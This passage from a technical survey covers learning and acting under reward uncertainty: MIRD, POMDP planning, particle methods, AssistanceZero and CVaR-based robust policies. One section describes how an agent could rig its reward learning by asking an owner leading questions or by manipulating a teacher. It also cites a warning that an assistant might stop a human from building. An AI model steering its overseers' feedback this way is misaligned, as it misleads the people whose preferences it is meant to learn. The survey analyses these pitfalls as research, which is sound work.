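A scale that people can interpret is easier to defend, for example one that gives two reference outcomes the same values under every sample. The lawn samples all value a unit of time at 1, so the lawn penalty is measured in time. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* suggests that in machine translation, showing raters a correct and an incorrect reference translation might fix the ends of their scales. Every anchor is still an assumption. The robot's scale assumes that the owner cares about time,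 and an owner who didn't care about it at all would need an infinite lawn penalty. Another option is to stretch every sample to the same range between worst and best outcome, but this makes an owner who barely cares look the same as one who cares a great deal.

A reward function's zero point matters less when the agent maximizes average return. Adding 20 to every return under R₂ raises each action's average by 10, so C is still best. Worst-case planning does depend on the zero point, which is why the planner in *Inverse Reward Design* needed a reference point. Even for a risk-neutral agent, adding a constant at each step can change which plan is best if the plans differ in length. Ignoring discounting, an extra 1 per step in a sample with weight 0.5 adds 5 to the average return of a ten-step plan but only 1 to that of a two-step plan.

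### When two sources of reward information conflict

Sometimes two sources give definite but conflicting reward functions. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but usually eats cake. Perhaps she says this to impress her friends, or perhaps she wants to eat healthily but gives in to temptation. Either way, at least one of the inference methods uses a wrong model of her.

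Bayes' rule handles conflicts between sources badly. Suppose Alice's statement has a likelihood of 0.001 if she wants cake and 0.9 if she wants toast, while her meals have a likelihood of 0.9 if she wants cake and 0.001 if she wants toast. If she wants pasta, both likelihoods are 0.05. The products are 0.0009 for cake, 0.0009 for toast and 0.0025 for pasta. With equal priors, pasta gets 58 per cent of the belief, although neither source supports it.

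Adding the two reward functions together avoids this problem but hides the conflict, and whichever source uses larger numbers tends to win. Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose a method called Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), which mixes the behaviours that the two rewards lead to:

1. Draw a number b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a batch of trajectories, each from an agent that optimises the first reward with probability b and the second reward otherwise.
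3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to fit a single reward function to the whole batch. The fitted reward leads a noisily optimal agent to the same feature expectations as the batch.

Each run produces one reward sample, so repeated runs produce an equally weighted set. The behaviour under each sample has feature expectations αμ₁ + (1 − α)μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are those of the two original rewards and α is between 0 and 1. Its return under the true reward is therefore a weighted average of the returns from following each original reward, so an agent that follows any one sample does at least as well as it would with the worse of the two originals. An agent that plans with the average of the samples doesn't have this guarantee, because behaviour that isn't optimal under any sample can be optimal under their average, as C was above.

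Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested MIRD in a small simulated kitchen where the agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast. It can't undo any of these steps. To keep its options open, the agent subtracts a penalty from the value of each action:

λ Σ_i w_i max(Q_i(s, wait) − Q_i(s, a), 0)

Here Q_i is the optimal action value under sample i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An action is penalised if it lowers value under some samples, even when other samples favour it. The mean reward alone would not show these losses.

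In one test, the first source gave cake a reward between 0.01 and 0.7, and the second gave toast a reward of 1. The desired behaviour was to make dough, which both dishes need, and then stop. An agent that added the two rewards always made toast. An agent using MIRD made toast far less often, because even a weak reward for cake leads to cake-making, which contributes to the mixture. It sometimes did nothing, because the fitting step can assign dough a negative reward.

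Mixing behaviours also narrows the belief. In another test, one source gave cake a reward of 3, the other gave toast a reward of 3, and both gave pasta a reward of 1. Following either source alone would not lead to pasta, so the MIRD agent made dough and lost the option of pasta, which is a mistake if both high rewards are errors. A variant, MIRD-IF, also includes rewards that take each feature's value from either source, including one where only pasta is worth making. Its agent kept the flour, which is needlessly cautious if Alice does want cake or toast.

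A belief that is too broad can stop the agent from acting even when the sources agree that the outcome is good. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried treating the two rewards as noisy measurements with Gaussian errors. When one source gave cake a reward of 1 and the other about 0.1, the resulting belief still included a 22 per cent probability that cake was undesirable, so the agent didn't bake.

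The MIRD experiments repeated each test with only five random seeds, and most of the conflicting rewards were written by hand. MIRD also needs a complete run of inverse reinforcement learning for every sample, which, according to the paper, could require too much computation to be practical in realistic environments.

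## How do the samples enter value estimates when the agent will keep learning?

If the agent will hear from the person again, it can't estimate an action's value from the mean reward alone, because that value also depends on what the agent may learn after taking the action. The agent can account for this by treating the right reward function as a hidden, unchanging part of the state.

### Values that depend on the belief

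The full state is then the pair (s, θ). The agent sees s but not θ, which makes the task a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Its actions can change s but not θ. After each action the person gives a response d, which may be an answer, a correction or silence, and the agent uses it to update its sample weights. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't see the reward it collects at each step, because those rewards would reveal θ.

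In a POMDP, the visible state and the belief together contain everything the agent needs for the best decision. With N reward samples, the belief is a list of weights w, so the value is a function V(s, w) that satisfies

V(s, w) = max_a { Σ_i w_i r_i(s, a) + γ Σ_d P(d) E[V(s′, w^d)] }

P(d) = Σ_i w_i p(d | s, a, θ_i)

w_i^d = w_i p(d | s, a, θ_i) / P(d)

The first term in the braces is the average immediate reward. The second sums over the person's possible responses to action a, multiplying each response's probability, averaged over the samples, by the value of the sample set after that response has changed the weights. E is the average over next states.

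Take the three-action example again, where A returns +10 under R₁ and −10 under R₂, B does the reverse, and C returns 4 under both. Each of these actions ends the task. The robot can also wait, or pay 1 to ask the owner, who names the right reward function with probability 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the equation gives:

| Weight on R₁ | Best final action | Its average return | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
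| 0.50 | C | 4 | 4.40 |
| 0.80 | A | 6 | 5.67 |
| 0.94 | A | 8.82 | 6.94 |

The robot should therefore ask once and follow the answer. One answer raises the weight on one of the two rewards from 0.5 to 0.8, and the matching action then returns 6 on average, so asking is worth 0.9 × 6 − 1 = 4.4. A second question would lower the expected return. If the owner were right only 70 per cent of the time, asking would be worth 2.7 at the start, and the robot should take C.

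### The shortcut of averaging Q-values

Solving this equation is hard because the weights can take a continuum of values. A popular shortcut is to plan once for each sample, as if its reward function were known to be right, and then average the resulting action values:

Q_avg(s, a) = Σ_i w_i Q_i(s, a)

The agent can plan once for each of the N sampled reward functions and average the resulting action values, Q_i, using the samples' weights. The POMDP literature calls this method QMDP. When the weights change, the agent only has to recompute the average. But Q_i is the value of an action for an agent that will pursue reward i from the next step onward, so the average assumes that the agent will know the right reward function after one step, whatever action it takes.

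In the example, this gives waiting a value of 9 and asking a value of 8. A robot using the shortcut never gives up reward for information that it assumes will arrive anyway. So it waits, learns nothing, keeps the same weights and goes on waiting forever. An agent that plans with the mean reward doesn't ask either, but it takes C and gets 4.

The two shortcuts err in opposite directions, and the correct value lies between them:

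V(mean reward) ≤ V(s, w) ≤ max_a Q_avg(s, a) ≤ Σ_i w_i V_i(s)

Here V_i is the optimal value if reward i is known. In the example the four numbers are 4, 4.4, 9 and 10.

The loss from averaging Q-values can be large in practice. Lim and colleagues compared planners on several simulated tasks with hidden positions rather than hidden rewards. On Light Dark, averaged Q-values scored 3.28, and a tree search over weighted particle sets scored 58.9. On a submarine hunt, the scores were 28.0 and 86.0. On laser tag, averaging did only slightly worse, with −10.4 against −8.96.

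Tan and Xu (2026), in *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters*, show what determines the size of the error. They use the gap between the last two quantities in the chain above,

Ξ = Σ_i w_i V_i(s) − max_a Σ_i w_i Q_i(s, a),

which is the value lost by having to choose one action for all samples at once. The gap is zero if a single action is best under every sample that has weight. Uncertainty that doesn't affect the choice of action therefore does no harm.

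They also describe a compromise. The agent searches d steps ahead with the correct equation and uses averaged Q-values only at the end of the search. If Ξ is the largest gap over all beliefs, the error in the value is at most

γ^(d+1) Ξ / (1 − γ)

In a small test problem with γ = 0.8, the measured error fell from 0.314 with no search to 0.022 with twelve steps of search. This is a drop of about 20 per cent per step, as the formula predicts.

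The search must go deeper when the responses are less informative. The robot with the 80 per cent reliable owner keeps waiting if it searches six steps or fewer, but asks if it searches seven. Two steps are enough if the owner is always right. But a search tree of depth d with |A| actions and M possible responses can have (|A|M)^d nodes, which is ten million for five actions, two responses and seven steps. Tan and Xu use no belief search in their experiments with neural networks, and they name this as the main gap between their theory and practice.

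### What the particle guarantee covers

A tree search over weighted sets needs a way to simulate one step. The method of Lim and colleagues, applied to reward samples, works like this:

1. Pick one sample at random, in proportion to its weight, and pretend that it is the right reward function.
2. Simulate the action and the response of a person with that reward function.
3. Multiply the weight of every sample by the likelihood of the simulated response.
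4. Return the new weighted set, together with the average reward of the action under the old weights.

The weights are essential when responses vary continuously, like the force of a push on a robot arm. Some older planners keep only the particles whose simulated response matches exactly, and two continuous responses almost never do. POMCP, one of these planners, scored −14.86 on the Light Dark problem.

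Lim and colleagues prove that planning with enough particles comes close to planning with the exact belief. For a given belief and all actions, the optimal action values of the two problems differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Their proof uses this number of particles:

N = max{ (4V_max d∞ / λ)², (64V_max² / λ²) [D log(24|A|^((D+1)/D) V_max² D / λ²) + log(1/δ)] }

λ = ε(1 − γ)/2

V_max is a bound on the value, D is the number of steps and |A| is the number of actions. The term d∞ is the largest possible ratio of the probability of a series of responses given the hidden state to its average probability over the belief. The formula doesn't contain the number of states or reward features.

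The formula gives values of N far too large to use, so it is more useful for showing which quantities affect N. With rewards of at most 1 per step, γ = 0.9, five actions, seven steps, and an error of at most 1 with 95 per cent probability, N is about 320 million, even if the responses carry little information. Lim and colleagues note that a modest number of particles often works in practice.

For a reward learner, d∞ is the important one. Once d∞ exceeds about 22 in this example, N grows with its square. If the right reward function is one of K equally probable candidates, d∞ cannot exceed K, no matter how many responses the learner receives. With continuous rewards, d∞ has no upper limit and grows as the feedback narrows the belief. In the earlier case of ten features, each narrowed to a tenth of its range, d∞ is at least ten billion.

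The proof allows a fixed reward function because it does not require the hidden part of the state to change. The second part of the result, that an agent that replans after every response will perform almost optimally, is harder to apply. It assumes that the agent updates its belief exactly between decisions and draws fresh particles from it each time. An agent that keeps reweighting one set of reward samples doesn't meet this assumption, because its weights degenerate. It would need MCMC moves or a new chain between decisions, and the guarantee would then hold only to the extent that these reproduce the exact posterior.

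Tan and Xu analyse an agent that tracks its belief with a particle filter, but they assume that the hidden state mixes. This means that, with at least some minimum probability, the next hidden state is drawn from a distribution that is the same whatever the current state is, so old errors in the belief fade. Their regret bound doesn't cover a fixed reward function, because a person with θ₁ never turns into a person with θ₂.

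### When the human plans too

So far the human has only responded, but in an assistance game the human acts in the same environment as the machine. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. If the human follows a fixed policy, finding the machine's best policy again means solving a POMDP. But a human who knows that the machine is learning may choose actions that teach it. The human's policy then depends on the machine's, and the two have to be found together.

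One way to do this is to imagine a coordinator who chooses the robot's action and, for every possible θ, what the human would do. With ten candidate reward functions and five human actions there are 5¹⁰ such rules, nearly ten million, for each robot action. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this explosion in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update for Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They use the fact that the human already knows θ. Fix a plan for the robot, consisting of an action a_R now and a continuation for each human action a_H. The plan's value to a human with reward θ is

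α(s, θ) = max over a_H of { r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ E[α_{a_H}(s′, θ)] },

where α_{a_H} is the value of the continuation that follows a_H. The human's best action can be found separately for each θ, which takes 10 × 5 = 50 comparisons instead of ten million. The robot then picks the plan with the highest Σ_i w_i α(s, θ_i). The human's choice takes the robot's later behaviour into account, so teaching emerges without a special rule. To model a human who makes mistakes, one replaces the maximum with an average over noisy choices.

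To teach well, a human needs to know what the robot currently believes. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier models of teaching for assuming this knowledge. It gives the simulated human a particle filter whose particles are guesses about the robot's entire belief rather than reward functions. After each round, the human updates every guess as the robot would have updated its belief, reweights it by how well it predicts the robot's next action, and applies systematic resampling. The human's action values then depend on this estimate of the robot's belief.

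The robot's update is deterministic and uses only actions that both players see, so the particles differ only in what the robot might have believed at the start. Li and colleagues model the robot as always taking its best action, so a particle loses all its weight if it predicts an action other than the one the robot takes.

They tested the method with 100 particles in two small simulated worlds, without real people, and averaged ten runs. In one world, the human and the robot choose ingredients for a dish that only the human knows. With this method, the robot ended with more belief in the right dish than with any of three others, including two versions of Malik and colleagues' planner. It also earned the most reward in the larger kitchens, which had eight or ten recipes. These results are hard to attribute to the particle filter alone, because the simulated human's values also changed with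 the method.

A second experiment varied the human's rationality parameter β. At β = 0.5, the human's estimate of the robot's belief never settled. At β = 1, 5 and 10, it settled after about 260, 140 and 80 steps, respectively. But the robot ended with less belief in the correct dish at β = 10 than at β = 5. Li and colleagues suggest that very rational humans take fewer actions that teach the robot.

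### AssistanceZero: a network in place of the set

These games have at most a few dozen candidate rewards. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ candidate rewards, in which an assistant that cannot see the plan tries to help a human build a house in the video game Minecraft. The goal is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types. Even a billion samples from this space would almost certainly not include the right house.

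The assistant uses a recurrent neural network instead of stored samples. The network takes the game's history as input and predicts the probability of each block type in every cell. It also predicts the human's next action, the value of the situation and a good action for the assistant. A tree search uses these predictions to simulate the results of different actions. During training the true house is available, so the network learns to predict it directly.

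Separate probabilities for each cell cannot express a belief such as "the walls are either all three blocks high or all four". This doesn't affect the estimate of immediate reward, which is 1 for a correct block and −1 for an incorrect one. If the network gives a block a probability p of being correct, the expected immediate reward for placing it is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only if p is above one half. The links between cells matter when the human corrects something. The assistant doesn't apply Bayes' rule to a joint belief, so the network must have learned from earlier games that one broken block is evidence about the rest of the wall.

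Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard method that learns a policy without separate predictions. It mostly learned to do nothing, because an assistant that doesn't know the goal makes many mistakes early on. They then compared the methods on 1,000 unseen houses with a simulated human:

| Assistant | Share of house the assistant built | Human actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 |
| Best version of PPO | 7% | 191 |
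| AssistanceZero | 27% | 158 |

The search helped during training by producing better examples for the policy to learn from, so switching it off afterward made no difference.

In a study with real players, each participant built the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate such a helper. On a five-point scale, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the human helper's at 4.0 and the imitator's at 1.7. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that it removed a whole group of wrong blocks after they had broken one or two.

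Laidlaw and colleagues also tested Boltzmann rationality, the standard model of a noisily rational human. They trained a simulated builder that approximates it and measured how well the builder predicted real players' actions. Its cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, was about 12. A model that imitated recorded players scored about 2, although the recordings covered only 18 games by five people. Their final human model combines imitation with planning. It predicts people nearly as well as pure imitation does and builds at a human pace.

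### Giving the weighted set to a network

A compromise is to keep the weighted set but replace the search with a trained policy and value network that takes the set as input. An ordinary network takes a fixed number of inputs in a fixed order, but the samples have no order and their number may vary. The agent therefore needs an encoder to turn the set into a fixed-length vector that doesn't depend on how the samples are ordered.

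The simplest way to encode a belief is by its mean and covariance, but these can leave out information that matters for a decision. Suppose one belief about the lawn penalty puts weight 0.5 on each of 1 and 3, and another puts 0.75 on 2 and 0.125 on each of 0 and 4. Both have mean 2 and variance 1. Crossing the lawn saves 3, so it can lose reward only under the second belief, where the penalty could be 4.

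Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026), in *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, compared nine encoders with the same particle filter and the same learning algorithm. One family uses the cumulant-generating function,

K(t) = log Σ_i w_i exp(t · x_i),

evaluated at several probe points t, where x_i is a particle. Its gradient is the mean of the particles after their weights have been multiplied by exp(t · x_i), which emphasises those that lie far out in the direction of t. At t = 2, the gradient is 2.96 for the first lawn belief and 3.80 for the second, so the network can tell them apart.

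The other family consists of small trained networks. Deep Sets processes each particle separately and takes a weighted sum of the results. PointNet also processes each particle separately, but it keeps the largest value of each output across the particles instead of summing. The Set Transformer lets particles influence each other's encodings before it combines them.

When the encoders learned from reward alone, Deep Sets, PointNet and the gradient features were the most reliable across eight tasks. The Set Transformer did best overall, but only if the researchers first trained it on a suitable prediction task. Training it to reconstruct the particles helped in some tasks and did little in others, so an encoding that preserves the belief accurately is not always a good basis for decisions. Training an encoder to predict the answer directly could hurt performance when the agent still had to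 gather information, because the encoding then lost the uncertainty.

All the particles in these tasks are hidden states of the world, not reward functions. The closest case to a fixed reward is a game in which the agent must guess an integer between 1 and 50 that stays the same throughout. The observations also reveal whether the integer is odd or even, so the belief has weight only on odd integers or only on even ones. No encoder trained from reward alone was right more than 57 per cent of the time. After training to predict the posterior, all three set networks reached 87 per cent. This game used the exact posterior with one particle per integer, so it doesn't show how well the encoders work with a small or degenerate set of samples.

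### When the agent can influence what it learns

An agent that accounts for its future belief updates when planning can predict that some actions lead to beliefs under which it expects more reward. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) warn that such an agent may steer its learning towards rewards that are easy to obtain.

Suppose a household robot thinks it equally likely that the owner wants cleaning, which is worth 10, or cooking, which is worth 2. Doing the wrong chore is worth nothing. The robot can ask a neutral question and get an honest answer, or a leading question ("You'd like me to clean, wouldn't you?") to which this owner always agrees. Either costs 0.5. Now suppose the robot can predict that the owner will agree, but its update rule still treats every yes as honest:

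| | No question | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value by the robot's own calculation | 5 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| Average value to the owner | 5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The robot asks the leading question, becomes certain that the owner wants cleaning, and cleans. Its return is 9.5 if the owner wanted cleaning and −0.5 otherwise. Cleaning without asking would have returned 10 and 0 in those two cases, so asking first is worse under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues list such strictly dominated decisions among the pitfalls, along with refusing to learn and "learning" facts that the agent already knows.

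The Bellman equation at the start of this section doesn't have this flaw, because it uses one likelihood both to predict responses and to reweight the samples. Whatever the action, the weight of sample i therefore stays the same on average:

Σ_d P(d) w_i^d = Σ_d w_i p(d | s, a, θ_i) = w_i

In the example, the owner says yes to the leading question under both rewards, so the correct update leaves each weight at one half. The leading question is then worth 4.5, and the robot prefers the neutral one. The robot had an incentive to steer because it used a good model to predict the owner's answer but a poor one to interpret it. If it had wrongly expected honest answers when predicting as well as when interpreting, it would have valued the two questions equally.

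Such a mismatch could arise in a system like AssistanceZero, where a network predicts the human's actions and the goal with separate outputs. Training tends to make both predictions more accurate, but it doesn't force them to satisfy the identity above. In a related case, Laidlaw and colleagues tried to reduce noise by rewarding the PPO assistant only for correct blocks it placed itself, and they warn that this could give an assistant a reason to stop the human from building.

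Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the agent cannot steer it in this way. For weighted samples, this means that the expected final weights are the same for every policy. They call a process uninfluenceable if it works by learning facts about the environment that the agent's actions don't determine. The post *uninfluenceable agents* makes this precise by requiring that all uncertainty about the reward come from uncertainty about the initial state, in the actual environment or in an equivalent one. A fixed hidden θ meets this requirement. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the converse holds if the set of possible environments is rich enough.

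The difference matters when the agent has extra information. Suppose the robot will accept the word of whichever parent it asks, and each parent is equally likely to say "clean" or "cook". The robot can't change the expected weights by choosing whom to ask, but the answer still depends on that choice rather than on a fixed θ. If the robot overhears that one parent will say "clean" and the other "cook", it can choose the answer by choosing the parent. For this reason, *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* calls such processes unstable.

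An uninfluenceable learner can still have a strong reason to seek information. In an example from Armstrong's post *Reward function learning*, a human will tell the agent which of two rewards is right, and the answer doesn't depend on the agent's policy. The agent's best plan is to go and hear the answer before doing the task.

Neither condition protects the human from every kind of manipulation. An objection in the online discussion *learning and manipulating learning* uses the example of a candidate reward function that counts how often the teacher smiles. If the agent's actions cannot change the probability of this candidate, the process is unriggable, but the agent still gains by making the teacher smile by whatever means it has.

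## How do the samples enter a policy update that guards against bad cases?

A cautious agent needs to know how a policy performs under the samples that give it the lowest returns, because the average return can hide these cases. The usual measure is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst 1 − α share of the belief (the worst 10 per cent at α = 0.9).

### The average over the worst cases

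A policy has return v_i under reward sample i. To calculate CVaR, the agent sorts the samples from lowest return to highest and adds up their weights until the total reaches 1 − α. The last sample usually takes the total past 1 − α, so only part of its weight counts.

After the owner's first answer, the lawn robot's returns from crossing, measured against going around, were −1, 0, +1 and +2, with weights 0.113, 0.210, 0.307 and 0.370. At α = 0.8, the worst 20 per cent consists of the whole first sample and 0.087 of the second sample's weight:

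CVaR = (0.113 × (−1) + 0.087 × 0) / 0.2 = −0.56

Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula in 2000 that gives the same result as a maximum:

CVaR_α = max over σ of { σ − [1/(1 − α)] Σ w_i max(σ − v_i, 0) }

As σ rises, the first term grows at rate 1, and the subtracted term grows at a rate equal to the total weight of the samples below σ, divided by 1 − α. The expression therefore rises until the samples below σ have a total weight of 1 − α, then falls. Its maximum lies at one of the N returns, so the agent only has to try those. In the lawn example, σ = −1 gives −1, σ = 0 gives −0.56 and σ = 1 gives −1.18.

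The best σ is roughly the value at risk, the return at the edge of the worst 1 − α share of cases. Value at risk is a poor objective because it ignores how bad the cases beyond that edge are. Optimising a policy for it is also NP-hard, whereas CVaR leads to a convex problem.

Notation varies between papers. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that some authors average the opposite tail because they count costs instead of rewards. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), α is the size of the tail, so α = 0.1 there means α = 0.9 here.

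That paper also applies CVaR to the spread of a language model's responses under a single reward model. CVaR over reward samples guards against being wrong about the reward, but not against unlucky trajectories, because each v_i is already an average over trajectories. In the earlier three-action example, A returns +10 under R₁ and −10 under R₂, and B does the reverse. An agent that chooses between them by coin toss averages 0 under both rewards, so its CVaR over the reward samples is 0, even though every run ends with +10 or −10.

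### Balancing the mean and the tail

An agent that looks only at the tail can become useless, like a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy road. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (BROIL), Brown and colleagues therefore maximise a mixture:

λ Σ w_i v_i + (1 − λ) CVaR_α

At λ = 1 this is the average return, and the best policy is the one that is optimal for the mean reward function. At λ = 0 only the tail counts. With the numbers above, the lawn robot should cross if λ is more than 0.38.

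If the environment is small and its transition probabilities are known, a linear program finds the best policy exactly. Its main unknowns are the discounted action counts u(s, a), from which the return under sample i follows as before: v_i = Σ u(s, a) r_i(s, a). The other unknowns are σ and a shortfall z_i for each sample:

maximise λ Σ w_i v_i + (1 − λ) { σ − [1/(1 − α)] Σ w_i z_i }

subject to

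z_i ≥ σ − v_i and z_i ≥ 0 for every sample,

Σ_a u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′) for every state, with u ≥ 0

The last condition requires visits to a state to equal the probability p₀(s) of starting there plus the discounted later arrivals. Larger shortfalls lower the objective, so the solver makes each z_i as small as the constraints allow, which is max(σ − v_i, 0). The standard form in the paper's appendix has a plus sign before the shortfall term, but with that sign the program would have no finite solution. The agent gets the policy by dividing each u(s, a) by the sum of u(s, a) over all actions in that state.

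Brown and colleagues tried this on a standard maintenance problem. A machine ages through four states, and in each state the factory can replace parts or do nothing. The cost of parts follows a normal distribution, while the cost of doing nothing follows a gamma distribution with a low mean but a tail that grows as the machine ages. They drew 2,000 reward functions from this prior and set α = 0.99, so the tail consisted of the 20 worst samples.

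At λ = 1 the best policy never replaces anything, since doing nothing costs less on average. At λ = 0 it always replaces parts in the oldest state and replaces them with some probability in the second and third. The policies in between had a slightly lower average return but a much better tail. They randomise because the action that costs more differs between samples, so mixing the two actions avoids the worst outcome of either.

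The program scales reasonably well. An ordinary laptop solved it for a grid of 3,600 states in about two minutes, not counting the time to draw the samples.

### Bad compared with what?

Like worst-case planning, CVaR is sensitive to adding a constant to every return under one sampled reward function. With two equally likely reward functions and α at 0.5 or higher, CVaR is the worse of the two returns. In the earlier example, action C returns 4 under both reward functions, while D returns 20 under R₁ and −10 under R₂, so C is preferred with a CVaR of 4 against −10. If 30 is added to every return under R₂, C returns 4 and 34 and D returns 20 under both. D is then preferred with a CVaR of 20 against 4, although the ranking of the actions under each reward function is unchanged.

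One remedy is to measure every return against a baseline. Brown and colleagues subtract the return of the person who gave the demonstrations, which for linear rewards gives

v_i = θ_i · (μ(π) − μ_E),

where μ_E is the demonstrator's feature expectations. A constant added to a sample's returns now cancels. If the policy collects a feature exactly as often as the demonstrator did, uncertainty about that feature cancels too. The agent therefore tends to copy the demonstrator where the samples disagree, and it can still do better than the demonstrator where they agree.

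One experiment compared the two versions on a small grid of white and red cells, giving the agent 2,000 posterior samples. The single demonstration reached the exit through white cells only, which left the cost of red uncertain. With λ = 0 and no baseline, the policy took a short cut through a red cell, because white cells might also have a high cost and a long detour was therefore risky. With the baseline, the policy at λ = 0 avoided red completely, because the demonstrator had never entered it. Both policies are cautious, but they guard against different risks. The baseline version suits users who want the agent to stay close to what people have done.

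### A policy gradient for larger environments

The linear program needs a list of all states and known transition probabilities, neither of which is available for a robot arm with continuous joint angles. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) adapts the objective to such cases with a method called PG-BROIL.

A policy-gradient method represents the policy by a function with adjustable parameters, often a neural network. It runs the policy, then changes the parameters so that actions which turned out better than usual become more probable. For one reward function, the direction of the change is

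∇v = E[Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) A(s_t, a_t)],

where the advantage A = Q − V is the amount by which an action beats the policy's average in that state.

PG-BROIL needs the gradient of the mixed objective. The mean contributes λ Σ w_i ∇v_i. For the CVaR term, the agent finds the best σ and then holds it fixed. Samples above σ contribute nothing, since max(σ − v_i, 0) is zero for them. Each sample at or below σ contributes w_i ∇v_i / (1 − α). Together this gives

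gradient = Σ w_i m_i ∇v_i

m_i = λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) if v_i ≤ σ, and m_i = λ otherwise

One round of learning then works like this:

1. Run the current policy and record a batch of trajectories.
2. Add up the rewards along these trajectories under each of the N reward samples. The averages are v₁, …, v_N.
3. Try each v_i as σ and keep the one that maximises the Rockafellar-Uryasev expression.
4. For every recorded action, compute the combined advantage Σ w_i m_i A_i(s_t, a_t).
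5. Make an ordinary policy-gradient update with the combined advantage.

The agent scores the same trajectories with each of the N sampled reward functions, so it needs no more data from the environment than a learner with one reward function. Gathering that data is often the slowest part of reinforcement learning. Scoring 4,000 steps with 20 samples requires 80,000 reward evaluations, which is little computation. The samples may come from a prior, an MCMC run or a fitted distribution. Bajgar and colleagues, for instance, also derive risk-sensitive policies from the Gaussian over action values in their 2026 method.

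### A small chance of a large loss

In one of Javed and colleagues' tests, a simulated point-like robot must reach a goal and can cut through a grey region. Each step there adds an unknown amount b to its reward. (The printed reward formula subtracts b, but the accompanying text treats positive values as good, so b must be a bonus.) The prior for b has five values. With α = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, a policy that spends one step in the region leads to these weights in the update:

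| b | Probability | Multiplier m | Weight in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| −500 | 0.05 | 5.5 | 0.275 |
| −40 | 0.05 | 5.5 | 0.275 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.100 |
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.150 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.200 |

The mean of b is +5, so a risk-neutral robot crosses. The first two values make up the worst 10 per cent of the belief, so CVaR is (−25 − 2)/0.1 = −270. The value at risk is 0, which does not reflect the possible loss of 500. In the update, the two bad values count for 55 per cent of the belief instead of 10, and the average of b falls to −132.5.

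If avoiding the region is worth zero, crossing for one step is better only when

5λ − 270(1 − λ) > 0,

so λ must exceed about 0.98. In the actual test a detour is not free, because at every step the robot loses the square of its distance from the goal. If the detour costs 100 in total, the robot should cross once λ exceeds 0.62. In the experiment, the robot drove straight through at high λ, partly avoided the region at 0.45 and almost entirely avoided it at low values.

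The right λ therefore depends on the task. In another test, a cart moves along a track, and its reward is its position times an unknown factor with seven equally likely values from −1 to 0.2. Moving one unit to the left gains 0.4 on average and loses 0.2 in the worst case, so it is worthwhile when λ exceeds one third. A designer who found λ = 0.5 sensible for the cart would get a robot that refuses nearly every risk in the grey region. Javed and colleagues also found that λ had little or no effect on behaviour unless α was above 0.8.

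With few samples, the update can also exaggerate the tail. The rule v_i ≤ σ counts the full weight of the sample at σ, even if only part of that weight belongs to the tail. The grey-region test used α = 0.96, so the tail holds 4 per cent of the belief. The sample at −500 has a weight of 5 per cent, so the rule makes the CVaR part of the gradient 25 per cent too large.

Learning became unstable near λ = 0. In the grey-region test, the policy trained with λ = 0 had a worse mean and CVaR than the one trained with λ = 0.2. Javed and colleagues suspect that the jump in m_i at σ causes the instability. Suppose an agent can choose only A or B from the three-action example. When it picks A more often than B, R₂ is the worse case and the update pushes it toward B. As soon as it picks B more often, R₁ becomes the worse case and the update pushes it back toward A just as strongly.

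To test this explanation, they replaced CVaR with the entropic risk measure,

−(1/κ) log Σ w_i exp(−κ v_i),

which has no jumps. Here each sample's weight in the gradient is proportional to w_i exp(−κ v_i), so it rises smoothly as the return falls. The results were similar to those with CVaR, which suggests that the jump is not the whole problem.

### What the 2021 experiments found

Javed and colleagues then tested the method on rewards learned from a few ranked demonstrations. They drew the reward samples with Bayesian REX, which learns from rankings over fixed features. For comparison, they trained a policy on the mean of such samples, listed in the table as "mean reward".

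| Task and measure | Mean reward | PG-BROIL |
|---|---|---|
| TrashBot: pieces of trash collected | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 8.4 ± 0.5 |
| TrashBot: steps in the grey region | 1.2 ± 1.7 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |
| Reacher: steps in the uncertain region | 13.5 ± 35.0 | 1.7 ± 7.2 |
| Reacher: steps at the target | 94.5 ± 70.1 | 102.0 ± 60.5 |

In TrashBot, a robot should collect trash in a white area and stay out of the grey area around it. It learned from three comparisons between trajectories that one of the researchers had steered by hand. The reward had three features: being in grey, being in white and picking up trash. The higher-ranked trajectories also spent more time in white, so the mean reward gave white and trash about equal weight. A robot could therefore score well by staying in the white area and collecting nothing. But some samples gave white a negative weight. An idle robot does badly under those samples,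 so the tail term pushed it to collect trash.

The other methods in the comparison collected between 1.1 and 3.4 pieces. The TrashBot results are averages over ten random seeds, but they are for λ = 0.8, the best value Javed and colleagues tried. In a separate run they report in an appendix, PG-BROIL collected 9.2 pieces but spent 2.0 steps in the grey region.

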